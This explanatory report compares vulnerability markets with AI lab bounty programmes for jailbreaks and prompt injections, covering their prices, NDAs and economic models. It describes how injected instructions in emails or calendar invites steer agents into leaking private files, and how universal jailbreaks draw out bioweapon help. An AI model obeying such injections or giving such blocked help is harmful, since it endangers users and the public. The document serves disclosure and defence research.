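# What vulnerability market economics predicts about paying outsiders to find AI model flaws

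## How security flaws are bought and sold

A bug bounty is a firm's standing offer, under published rules, to pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems. Software companies have offered bounties since 1995, and a few AI developers now offer them for ways of getting around the limits they put on their models. Bounties are part of a wider trade in which government suppliers and criminals also bid for knowledge of flaws. Economists and security researchers have studied that trade for more than twenty years. An AI company can learn a good deal from their findings about what its money will buy, provided that flaws in AI models are enough like flaws in software.

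### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a program that lets an outsider manipulate the computer running it. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of a program that fetches an image without checking that the file is one, so an attacker can supply an executable program instead. The Love Letter virus of 2000 relied on a similar oversight. Its file name ended in ".TXT.vbs", but Windows displayed only the ".TXT", so people opened what looked like a harmless text file.

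An exploit is the working code or procedure that puts a flaw to use, and turning a flaw into an exploit can take a lot of work. Some flaws give an attacker direct access to a machine, but others are worth little until a skilled team chains several of them together. Herr and colleagues think an intelligence agency can do this but a less capable group often cannot. According to O'Reilly's *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?*, the vendor (the firm that makes the software) can start on a repair, or patch, as soon as it knows about the flaw, while an attacker may first have to pay for a lot of extra research. A flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, or has not yet fixed, is called a zero-day.

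### One flaw, three buyers

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain kind of malformed file can make a popular document reader run code chosen by the sender. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) sorts the possible sales of this flaw into white, grey and black markets.

In the white market, the vendor is the buyer. The researcher submits the steps that reproduce the flaw to the vendor's bounty programme. Staff triage the report by checking that the flaw is real, grading how serious it is and passing it to the right engineers. If somebody else has already reported the same flaw, the new report is a duplicate and usually earns nothing. Otherwise the vendor pays and issues a patch, and the flaw becomes public knowledge.

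A grey-market broker buys undisclosed flaws and resells them, mostly to governments that want to break into other people's computers. The trade is legal or semi-legal. Such a buyer generally wants a reliable exploit and the researcher's silence afterwards. Nobody tells the vendor, so the document reader stays open to attack on every computer that has it. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007), a former employee of the US National Security Agency, describes selling a flaw to a government buyer. He found the flaw in a common Linux program in the summer of 2005 and needed until July 2006 to clear the sale with his former employer. A friend's company took 10% for finding a buyer. The buyer agreed to pay $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, took it away to test, and still had no answer after two weeks. Miller settled for $50,000 with no conditions.

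The black market is the criminal trade in flaws, tools and stolen access. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) relays an account by Alexander Gostev, an analyst at the security firm Kaspersky, of one early sale. Around 1 December 2005 an unnamed person found a flaw in how Windows displayed one type of image. Writing the exploit took a few days, and by mid-December two or three rival Russian groups were selling the exploit for $4,000. Exploits for the flaw spread to thousands of websites, and Microsoft rushed out a patch in early January.

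A researcher can also turn down all three buyers and either report the flaw for free or announce it publicly, hoping to build a reputation.

### Why flaws are awkward goods

Buyers want proof of a flaw before they pay, but the proof gives away nearly everything they would be paying for. Miller imagines a seller who reveals only that the flaw is in a certain file-transfer server, can be exploited without a password, and belongs to a familiar class of programming error. Very little of the server's code runs before the password check, so the buyer can search that part and find the flaw without the seller's help. Naming the first affected version is just as risky, because the buyer can compare it with the previous one. Miller worked out a safer demonstration in which the two sides meet in person and the buyer installs a fresh copy of the software, from the buyer's own discs, on hardware the seller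 has brought. The seller then attacks it over a cable and takes the hardware home. This is slow and expensive, and the seller could still cheat by tampering with the hardware beforehand.

A buyer can still be cheated after paying. A flaw is information, so any number of people can hold it at once; economists call such goods non-rivalrous. A seller who has promised exclusivity still knows the flaw and can sell it again, perhaps under another name, and the first buyer will struggle to prove it. Dave Aitel, whose company bought flaws, told a reporter, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not." Buyers can also cheat by turning down the sale and keeping what they have learned. During those two weeks of waiting, Miller posted a cryptographic hash of his exploit to a public mailing list. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that can later show its owner had the text on a given date, without revealing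 it. The hash would have helped Miller show that the discovery was his, but it would not have got him paid.

A flaw can also lose its value quickly. An acquaintance of Miller's found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint on 20 January 2007. The two offered it to the government on 25 January and to security companies on 10 February. They agreed on a price of $12,000 with one of the companies, then learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw on 13 February. Sellers can rarely predict this, because the vendor or another researcher may find the same flaw at any time. The rediscovery rate, the share of known flaws that someone else finds independently within a stated period, measures this risk. Zrahia notes that a patch cuts a flaw's white-market price to zero, but its black-market price declines gradually because criminals can still use the flaw against machines whose owners have not installed the patch.

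Flaws therefore have no settled price. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, defines a flaw's value as the payoff a specific buyer expects from it, minus deductions including those for decay over time and the chance of rediscovery. Even after he was paid, Miller thought he might have undersold by a factor of ten.

A published bounty removes part of the trouble, because the finder knows where to go and roughly what a report will earn. The finder must still hand over the flaw before being paid, and then rely on the firm to judge it fairly.

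### From Netscape to the platforms

That reliance on the firm's judgement was already a complaint in 1995. On 10 October, Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test versions of Navigator 2.0, its leading web browser. The first person to report a severe security bug would get $1,000. Lesser security bugs earned a choice of company merchandise, and other severe bugs earned a place in a draw for 100 mugs and polo shirts. The number of winners was not capped. A spokesperson told Newsbytes that, as far as the company could determine, it was the first contest of its kind (*Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"*, 1995). In *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), Alice de 'nonymous, a pseudonymous member of the Cypherpunks mailing list, went through the rules line by line and noted that Netscape alone would decide which bugs were severe and did not promise to answer questions. The writer also estimated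 that the 50 mugs would cost Netscape about as much as one of its own shares.

Fisher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* mentions a magazine advertisement that used a similar idea before Netscape did, but it found few imitators. Netscape also had few imitators at first, and middlemen bought flaws instead. Cobalt's *The History of Bug Bounty Programs* dates the arrival of iDefense, a security company that paid researchers for flaws, to 2002. A rival, the Zero Day Initiative, bought 82 flaws in 2006 and had 532 registered researchers by the time Miller wrote.

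These companies were brokers, but they sold protection. In a passage that Financial Cryptography quotes, the economist Rainer Böhme wrote that they shared each new flaw with a closed group of paying subscribers. Some subscribers were vendors, who learned what to fix, and others were businesses that wanted to protect their systems before a patch came out. A year's subscription cost more than ten times the reward for a report. According to Fisher, direct payment by vendors took off when Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, opened its own bounty nine years after Netscape's.

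In the 2010s, specialised platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd began running bounty programmes for vendors. Most vendors with a programme now contract with one of these platforms (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*). The platform receives and triages reports, settles disputes and handles payment. The vendor chooses which systems are open to testing and how much to pay, while the platform decides who may take part. A programme also gives outsiders permission to test, without which a researcher who probes a company's systems may be breaking the law. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) includes this permission in its definition of a programme.

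### The first economic models

Academics took an interest in the market around the time middlemen entered it. In *Vulnerability markets*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Berlin in December 2005, Böhme called the market "neither structured nor liquid" and asked how to organise it. He compared five designs: bug challenges, in which the vendor posts a reward; auctions; brokers; cyber-insurance; and exploit derivatives. An exploit derivative is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a given security event occurs. A researcher who had found a flaw could buy such contracts cheaply, publish the flaw and collect. Böhme favoured insurance and especially derivatives, because their price would give a timely signal of how secure a product was. Miller saw the attraction for researchers but thought it would be hard to find enough traders.

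Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, asked whether computer users are better off when a company like iDefense pays for flaws or when a free public service, such as the US Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), collects reports from volunteers and warns everyone. In their model, one honest researcher and one attacker search for a single software flaw. The company first sets the researcher's reward and the users' subscription fee. The researcher and the attacker then choose how hard to search, and users decide whether to subscribe.

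Write *r* for the chance that the researcher, searching alone, would find the flaw during the product's lifetime, and *a* for the attacker's chance. If discovery is equally likely at any moment, then

- the researcher gets there first with probability *r*(1 − *a*/2);
- the attacker gets there first with probability *a*(1 − *r*/2).

If the researcher and the attacker each have a 0.4 chance of finding the flaw, each wins the race 32% of the time. If a reward raises the researcher's chance to 0.6, the researcher wins 48% of the time and the attacker 28%. The attacker in the model also searches less because its odds are worse, which lowers its share below 28%. On its own, then, paying researchers makes users safer.

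Once its subscribers are protected, the broker gains by leaking the flaw, because attacks on everyone else make a subscription more valuable and let it charge a higher fee. Kannan and Telang found that such a broker almost always leaves users worse off than the free service does, and that this can happen even when no volunteer reports a flaw. Banning leaks helps, but the paid market then beats the free service only under certain conditions. A publicly funded body that pays researchers and warns everyone did best.

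The paper deduces the leak from the broker's incentives and gives no example of a broker that did it. The leak also has little bearing on a company that buys flaws in its own product and repairs them for all its customers, since that company has no outsiders to frighten into subscribing. The useful part of the model for such a company is the race between researcher and attacker, which depends on the strong assumption that the product contains a single flaw, so whatever the researcher finds is no longer available to the attacker. In a product with thousands of flaws, the researcher and the attacker may never look at the same one.

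### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a chemical weapon, and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that these safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that people have found universal jailbreaks in even the most advanced models.

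In a prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and these instructions make the model act against its user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. It calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with legitimate powers that an outsider can steer for their own benefit.

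Prompt injections and jailbreaks have different victims and probably different buyers. In an injection, an assistant with access to a person's mailbox might read a message containing hidden instructions and forward private files to a stranger. The mailbox's owner has done nothing wrong and is harmed just as if a thief had exploited a flaw in the mail program. Anyone who pays for software exploits to get at other people's data has the same reason to pay for an injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The model gives its user forbidden help, and nobody's account or computer need be broken into. Any harm to others comes later, from what the user does with the help. The natural customer is someone who wants that help and cannot get it elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the NCSC and the UK AI Security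 Institute expect bounties for bypassing safeguards to help in the way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software. But the comparison with software fits injections much better than jailbreaks when it comes to who gets hurt.

Both also differ from software flaws in ways that affect what a buyer gets.

Software exploits can be unreliable, and Miller lists reliability among the factors that set their price. Language models usually pick their words partly at random as part of normal operation, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. A jailbreak that works on one attempt in ten will work at least once in twenty independent attempts about 88% of the time. A useful report therefore has to include a success rate, and if a triager tries the prompt twice and sees two refusals, that is only weak evidence against the report.

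**Severity.** Software firms can grade flaws on a shared public scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Grading a jailbreak means deciding how dangerous a piece of text is and how much it adds to what a determined person could find anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria that vary between companies, and have a motive to understate their severity. Both have reported jailbreaks to these companies, so they have first-hand experience of the process but also a stake in the dispute. A shared framework for grading jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks appeared only in 2026.

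A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and correct them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has pointed out that data shapes machine-learning models more than a programmer's logic does, so their flaws are often harder to pin down. A repair may stop only one phrasing of a jailbreak or the whole family, so the same payment could buy very different amounts of protection. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods can block an entire class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The outlook is poorer for prompt injections. An NCSC author quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* says developers cannot fully remove the risk and should limit the damage an attack can do.

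When a developer changes a leading AI model or its filters, the change usually reaches every user at once, because most people use these models over the internet, on computers that the developer controls. No unpatched copies remain for criminals to attack, so a jailbreak can lose its value within hours, even if a routine update breaks it by accident. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and modify them and the developer cannot recall the copies. One company's fix also does not protect another company's model, which is why *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, treats universal jailbreaks as a problem for vendors to coordinate on.

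## What AI labs pay outsiders for, and on what terms

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading AI developers that paid outsiders for jailbreaks. Both wanted universal jailbreaks that draw out dangerous biological information, and both dealt only with researchers who had applied, been vetted and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Prompt injections had more buyers. OpenAI and Google accepted reports of them from the public, and four developers had just put up prize money for a contest. The highest rewards still went to ordinary security flaws, which software firms have been buying since Netscape.

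| Programme | Flaws covered | Top reward | Entry and secrecy | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Ordinary security flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public; Bugcrowd's standard disclosure terms | Since April 2023 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injections and other harmful behaviour by AI agents; no jailbreaks | $7,500 | Public; the security bounty's rules, with additions | Announced March 2026, ongoing |
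| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks, biology only | $50,000 | By application; NDA | Ongoing since July 2026 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks, biology only | $35,000 | By application; NDA, even for fixed jailbreaks | Ongoing |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak channel | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | None | Anyone; no NDA, but publication only at a time agreed with Anthropic | Since mid-2026 |
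| Google's AI bounty | Prompt injections, data leaks, model theft; no jailbreaks | $20,000 | Public | Ongoing |
| Microsoft's AI bounty | Flaws in AI systems, graded on their own severity table | Varies with severity | Public | Ongoing |
| Meta's bounty | Privacy and security flaws; no jailbreaks | Nothing for jailbreaks | Public | Ongoing |
| SpaceXAI's bounty | Security flaws; no "model issues" | Nothing for jailbreaks | Public | Ongoing |
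| Gray Swan's IPI Black contest | Prompt injections | $300,000 in total prizes | Public | October to November 2026 |

### Jailbreaks

OpenAI's first biology bounty, in July 2025, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make its model answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh chat (OpenAI, 2025). The first team to get all ten answers using several different prompts would earn $10,000. Both prizes paid for the same ten answers, so the $15,000 difference is a rough price for universality, meaning one prompt that works on every question. OpenAI repeated both prizes that autumn for a newer model (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). Applicants had to send a short track record and a 150-word plan by 15 September, and testing began the next day (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025).

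The terms changed twice in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications on 23 April, cut the questions from ten to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. That left $25,000 for the first prompt to clear all five questions without triggering OpenAI's moderation, and smaller awards at its discretion. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher reward applied to GPT-5.5, which left the programme on 27 July, and to its successor, GPT-5.6. OpenAI promised to tell accepted researchers about later changes of scope, so people outside the programme may not learn which newer models it covers.

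Anthropic has also raised its reward while narrowing what it pays for. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers about cybersecurity and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000, dropped cybersecurity, and kept the programme open for about a week. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains that the 2025 programme targeted filters the company had not yet deployed.

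Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the current programme, which runs all year, pays up to $35,000 and covers only biological threats. Researchers attack Anthropic's filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Accepted researchers get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the live filters attached, and they see the harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. They can join at any time and submit as often as they like, which was impossible in the one-week round of 2025.

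OpenAI and Anthropic treat partial success differently. Under OpenAI's April rules, a researcher whose method got full answers to four questions out of five had no claim to the main reward and could only hope for a smaller one. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are, so a researcher with a comparable result could expect to earn something. The amount depends on an internal rubric, and Anthropic reserves the decision to itself.

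Both NDAs are broad. Under OpenAI's April terms, the NDA covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications. Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they take part in it. They may not describe a jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it, although Anthropic may itself publish whatever they submit. People who found software flaws used to accept an embargo of a few months and could then publish. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that someone who has reported such a jailbreak to one company cannot be sure that the NDA allows them to warn the others.

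Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks fall outside both bounties. Anthropic takes reports of them through a separate HackerOne channel, which appears to be unpaid, although accounts conflict. Anthropic announced the channel when it brought back its Claude Fable 5 model, which the US government had shut down days after launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak. In the announcement, Anthropic invited researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks for review but mentioned no reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, describe the channel as uncompensated. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, an aggregated news summary, instead calls it a bug-bounty programme.

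Its other terms are much looser than those of the biology bounty. Anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other developers, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. In 2024, a finder could have earned up to $15,000 from Anthropic for a universal jailbreak that included cybersecurity. A finder now gets no money for a cyber jailbreak but keeps the right to talk about it.

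Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI division of SpaceX, formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes two of Google's reasons: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google relies instead on the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither let them describe the method behind a jailbreak or came with any promise of action.

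SpaceXAI directs people with "model issues" to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One email is weak evidence of how the company handles reports in general, but the company has published no terms for people who write to that address.

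Paid jailbreak programmes were rarer still in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers that year, including xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and found a bounty on universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. It listed an OpenAI scheme that gave safety researchers early access to models, with no payments announced. The comparison does not include OpenAI's biology bounties, which have since raised the number of paying labs from one to two.

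### Prompt injections

OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March that pays for prompt injections. The program focuses mainly on OpenAI's agents, which are products that browse the web or act in a user's accounts. To qualify, an injection must make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with recommended fixes. OpenAI also accepts reports of agents doing forbidden things on OpenAI's website at scale, models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning, and ways to get around account bans.

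The announcement excludes jailbreaks and gives examples of reports OpenAI does not want, such as a model using rude language or repeating what a search engine would easily find. But OpenAI may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

The 50% rule makes reports easier to confirm, but it can exclude dangerous attacks. If 1,000 agents read a page containing an injection that works one time in five, the attacker hijacks about 200 of them, yet the injection does not qualify under the terms of the announcement. The detailed rules are more flexible. According to the Forum post, OpenAI accepts high-impact exploits that are partial or probabilistic if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

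When the post appeared, the programme had rewarded only six reports. The average payout over the previous three months was $250, which is also the minimum, so every payout in those months must have been $250. According to the post, the programme started in July 2025, so OpenAI may have run it quietly for some months before announcing it. The writer thinks the most likely explanation for the low figures is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but also suggests that too few researchers may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. The writer adds that OpenAI publishes too little about accepted and rejected reports for anyone to tell.

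Google offers more, up to $20,000 according to the same post, for the most serious class of AI flaw in one of its most important products. It ranks attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak private data highest, and it pays more for a flaw in Google Search than for the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research assistant. One example in scope is a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's AI system do things the recipient never intended. Google also pays for reports of ways to steal a model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model.

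Microsoft grades AI flaws on a separate severity table. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other company they studied, mainly to adjust its grading and prices. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute described Meta's bounty as covering privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data.

Developers also pay for prompt injections through contests, which have a fixed prize pool and a closing date. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for AI developers, opened its largest contest so far on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and that new attack scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November. Contestants work in simulated environments, where a hijacked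 agent cannot hurt anyone. A human has to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

The contest takes place on Gray Swan's public platform, which also has practice challenges for beginners. For more sensitive work, the company runs private arenas, sometimes with models that lack their usual safeguards, where it vets participants and has them sign NDAs. So contests, too, are split between open and secret programmes. Sponsors also benefit from knowing a contest's cost in advance. The $300,000 pot equals 40 top rewards from OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, but it cannot grow if contestants do unexpectedly well.

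### Ordinary security flaws

The security bounty is the oldest and busiest of OpenAI's three programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports 409 rewarded flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or about a dozen a month. An older version of OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules excluded problems with a model's behaviour from payment, but promised safe harbour (protection from legal action) to people who researched them within the rules. It also allowed for occasional rewards for academic work on model safety.

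The $100,000 ceiling dates from the spring of 2025, earlier than some coverage of the November 2026 increase might suggest. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced it along with other changes to the company's security programmes. The previous maximum was $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

In November 2026 OpenAI kept that ceiling but raised the rewards below it and added bonuses on top. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, partly because a reliable demonstration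 helps engineers isolate the bug. Researchers also earn larger bonuses as they move up five loyalty tiers, and OpenAI sets aside extra money for people who test newly launched features. With every bonus, the maximum reward is $172,000.

OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports awaiting a decision. It also promised to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days, which avoids disputes with researchers who reported just before the change. OpenAI's engineers also use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities. On 2 November, OpenAI announced an exercise in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use those models to attack its defences.

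### Terms across the industry

Most AI companies offer outsiders much less than this. Piao and colleagues merged product lists in nine AI-related categories from Gartner, a market-research firm, into a list of 264 companies. They searched bounty platforms, each company's website and the wider web for rules on reporting flaws, collected 168 documents, and extracted every passage about AI flaws. Two of the researchers separately labelled a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them then labelled the rest. The team also compared archived versions of the rules to find changes up to August 2025.

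Of the companies studied, 36% had no public channel for reports, 8% gave only a contact address or something similar, 16% had a formal policy but paid nothing, and 40% paid bounties. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that build their own models, about half mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel.

The companies that took a position on what counts as a reportable flaw leaned the same way as the big labs. Ten accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it. Piao and colleagues report the first two results as acceptance rates of 71% and 27%. These rates are easy to misread as shares of the industry, but they cover only 14 and 11 policies, and most of the 264 companies had written nothing on either subject.

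Companies that excluded AI flaws most often objected that reports showed too little impact (eight companies) or described expected model behavior (seven). Five objected to problems that nobody could reproduce consistently. Two, including OpenAI, said that a patch was impossible. OpenAI argued that model problems are poorly suited to bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Its 2026 safety bounty still partly reflects this view, since it pays for flaws outside the listed categories only if they have a discrete fix.

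These rules are recent and have changed quickly. The earliest mention of AI that the study found is from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes software for managing work, accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024. Some of the study's descriptions are now out of date. For example, it lists OpenAI among the companies that take AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel, but that stopped being true for prompt injections when the Safety Bug Bounty opened.

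Rules that mention AI also tend to give researchers better terms in general. Two-thirds of them contain some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of rules that do not mention AI, and 65% commit the company to a response time, compared with 31%. This is probably because companies with experienced security teams are more likely both to think about AI flaws and to have a decent policy already.

Only 33 of the bounty programmes published what they would pay for an AI flaw. Twenty used the same price list as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less, but none paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary flaw. The study also counted ten private programmes, but their details were not available. This gap matters particularly for jailbreaks, because OpenAI buys them only through private programmes.

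### Three prices at one lab

OpenAI offers the clearest price comparison because it pays for all three kinds of flaw. Before bonuses, it pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional security flaw, $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak and $7,500 for a prompt injection. The maximum for a jailbreak is nearly seven times that for a prompt injection, and it also exceeds the $30,000 maximum for an ordinary critical security flaw.

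OpenAI probably pays more for a jailbreak than for an injection because it is pricing the worst outcome that could follow, and help with a biological weapon is far worse than stolen emails. Direct harm to customers can't explain the gap, since an injection hurts OpenAI's own users and a jailbreak need not. The jailbreak is also a much narrower target, because a researcher has to defeat a fixed challenge on a named model, whereas many different injections into many products could each earn a reward. Some injections may also earn more than $7,500, because OpenAI moves reports between its safety and security programmes and could plausibly treat an injection that opened other people's accounts as a security flaw.

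Other labs rank the same flaws differently. Google pays up to $20,000 for a prompt injection and nothing for a jailbreak. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a biology jailbreak and nothing for a cyber one. It contributes to a shared pot for prompt injections and handles ordinary security flaws under a separate policy. A researcher who is good at only one kind of attack therefore has perhaps two or three labs to sell to, and those labs must accept the researcher before they will pay for jailbreaks.

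## Three views of what paying for flaws achieves

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks and Google does not, although both agree that jailbreaks do harm. They disagree about what a bounty can achieve. Some people think rewards improve safety because they attract skilled searchers who find flaws before attackers do. Others think buying flaws one at a time hardly lowers the risk, because too many remain or no quick patch exists. A more recent group of critics blames the terms that labs impose, above all secrecy, and doubts that higher rewards would make up for them.

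Each position rests on a few factual premises, numbered 1 to 11 below. Hardly anyone holds any of the positions in pure form. For example, Google pays generously for ordinary security flaws, and the critics of secrecy also want labs to pay.

### Rewards buy safety

When Anthropic opened its first jailbreak bounty in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) gave the standard argument for such programmes. They help a company find bugs it would have missed, and they give hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Anthropic has since set out a fuller version, which needs four things to be true:

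1. Higher rewards attract more skilled people, who send in more flaws worth fixing.
2. The firm removes many of those flaws before attackers can make full use of them.
3. A legal reward competes with illicit ones, so the firm hears of some flaws that finders would otherwise have sold or misused.
4. The record of attempts and payouts tells the firm how well its safeguards hold.

The case for paying well starts with how few people have the skill to find flaws. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get past an earlier version of the company's filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and those four averaged about 50 hours. Anthropic's bounty at the time paid up to $26,000, which the company calculated as $520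 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours.

That hourly rate leaves out everyone who fails. If bounty hunters succeeded only as often as those 339 people did, each would earn an average of about $307 from the top reward, plus any rewards for partial success. The researchers Anthropic accepts presumably succeed much more often. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic counts more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025 and gives the maximum reward as $45,000, which is higher than the figure on the programme's page.

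Premise 2 describes a race between researchers and attackers, like the one Kannan and Telang modelled. Anthropic thinks it can win even if the attacker finds a jailbreak first, because it expects an amateur trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company only has to find and fix the jailbreak before the attacker has finished, and any bounty hunter, other tester or person who posts jailbreaks online could expose it in that time. A thief who exploits a software flaw may need only a few minutes, so in this respect the argument for bounties could be stronger for biology jailbreaks than for software. Anthropic admits it may be wrong about the timescale, since an attacker might extract a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help.

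In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. In the February 2026 report, it said it had not learned of any since May 2025. This is encouraging, but Anthropic launched its upgraded filters and its standing bounty in the same month, and the filters alone might explain the result.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to Anthropic the claim that the lack of legitimate, well-paid channels is itself a risk, because a malicious finder may then sell a jailbreak on a black market. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) makes a milder claim, that the bounty encourages people to report jailbreaks that "might otherwise have been unreported, sold, or otherwise shared".

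The bounty may also make black-market sales harder to sustain. A seller who wants a jailbreak to keep working has to find buyers who will not report it, and the reward gives every buyer a reason to report. If, for example, each buyer has a 5% chance of reporting the jailbreak, selling to ten buyers instead of one raises the seller's risk of losing it from 5% to about 40%. Anthropic concludes that a seller would have to limit sales to a small group, which is unlikely to include a would-be weapon-maker. The threat of being reported would be more credible if anyone could claim the reward, but a criminal who has bought a jailbreak must currently pass Anthropic's vetting first.

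Anthropic accepts that premise 3 could fail. It says the programme may lose its effect if other buyers will pay more than the bounty for universal jailbreaks, and that one possible response is to raise the bounty. It therefore hires contractors to watch for jailbreaks on sale in black markets. By February 2026 they had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums, but Anthropic could not tell whether there were none or the contractors had failed to get into the right places.

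A bounty can be useful even when nobody wins it. Anthropic monitors the copy of the model that participants work on, and can train its filters on their failed attempts as well as their successes. It also expects the programme to give it a regular signal of how well its filters work. Anthropic says on the programme's page that it also aims to establish "one central legitimate channel" for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

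People who accept all this tend to want bigger and broader bounties. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls for higher rewards for the worst flaws, such as a jailbreak that guides a complete novice through making a weapon. It also proposes rewarding reports of almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, and dropping OpenAI's rule that an attack must work half the time, since a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. But the writer asks labs to measure whether their bounties help, because "it may turn out this all makes negligible difference".

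### Buying flaws one at a time hardly lowers the risk

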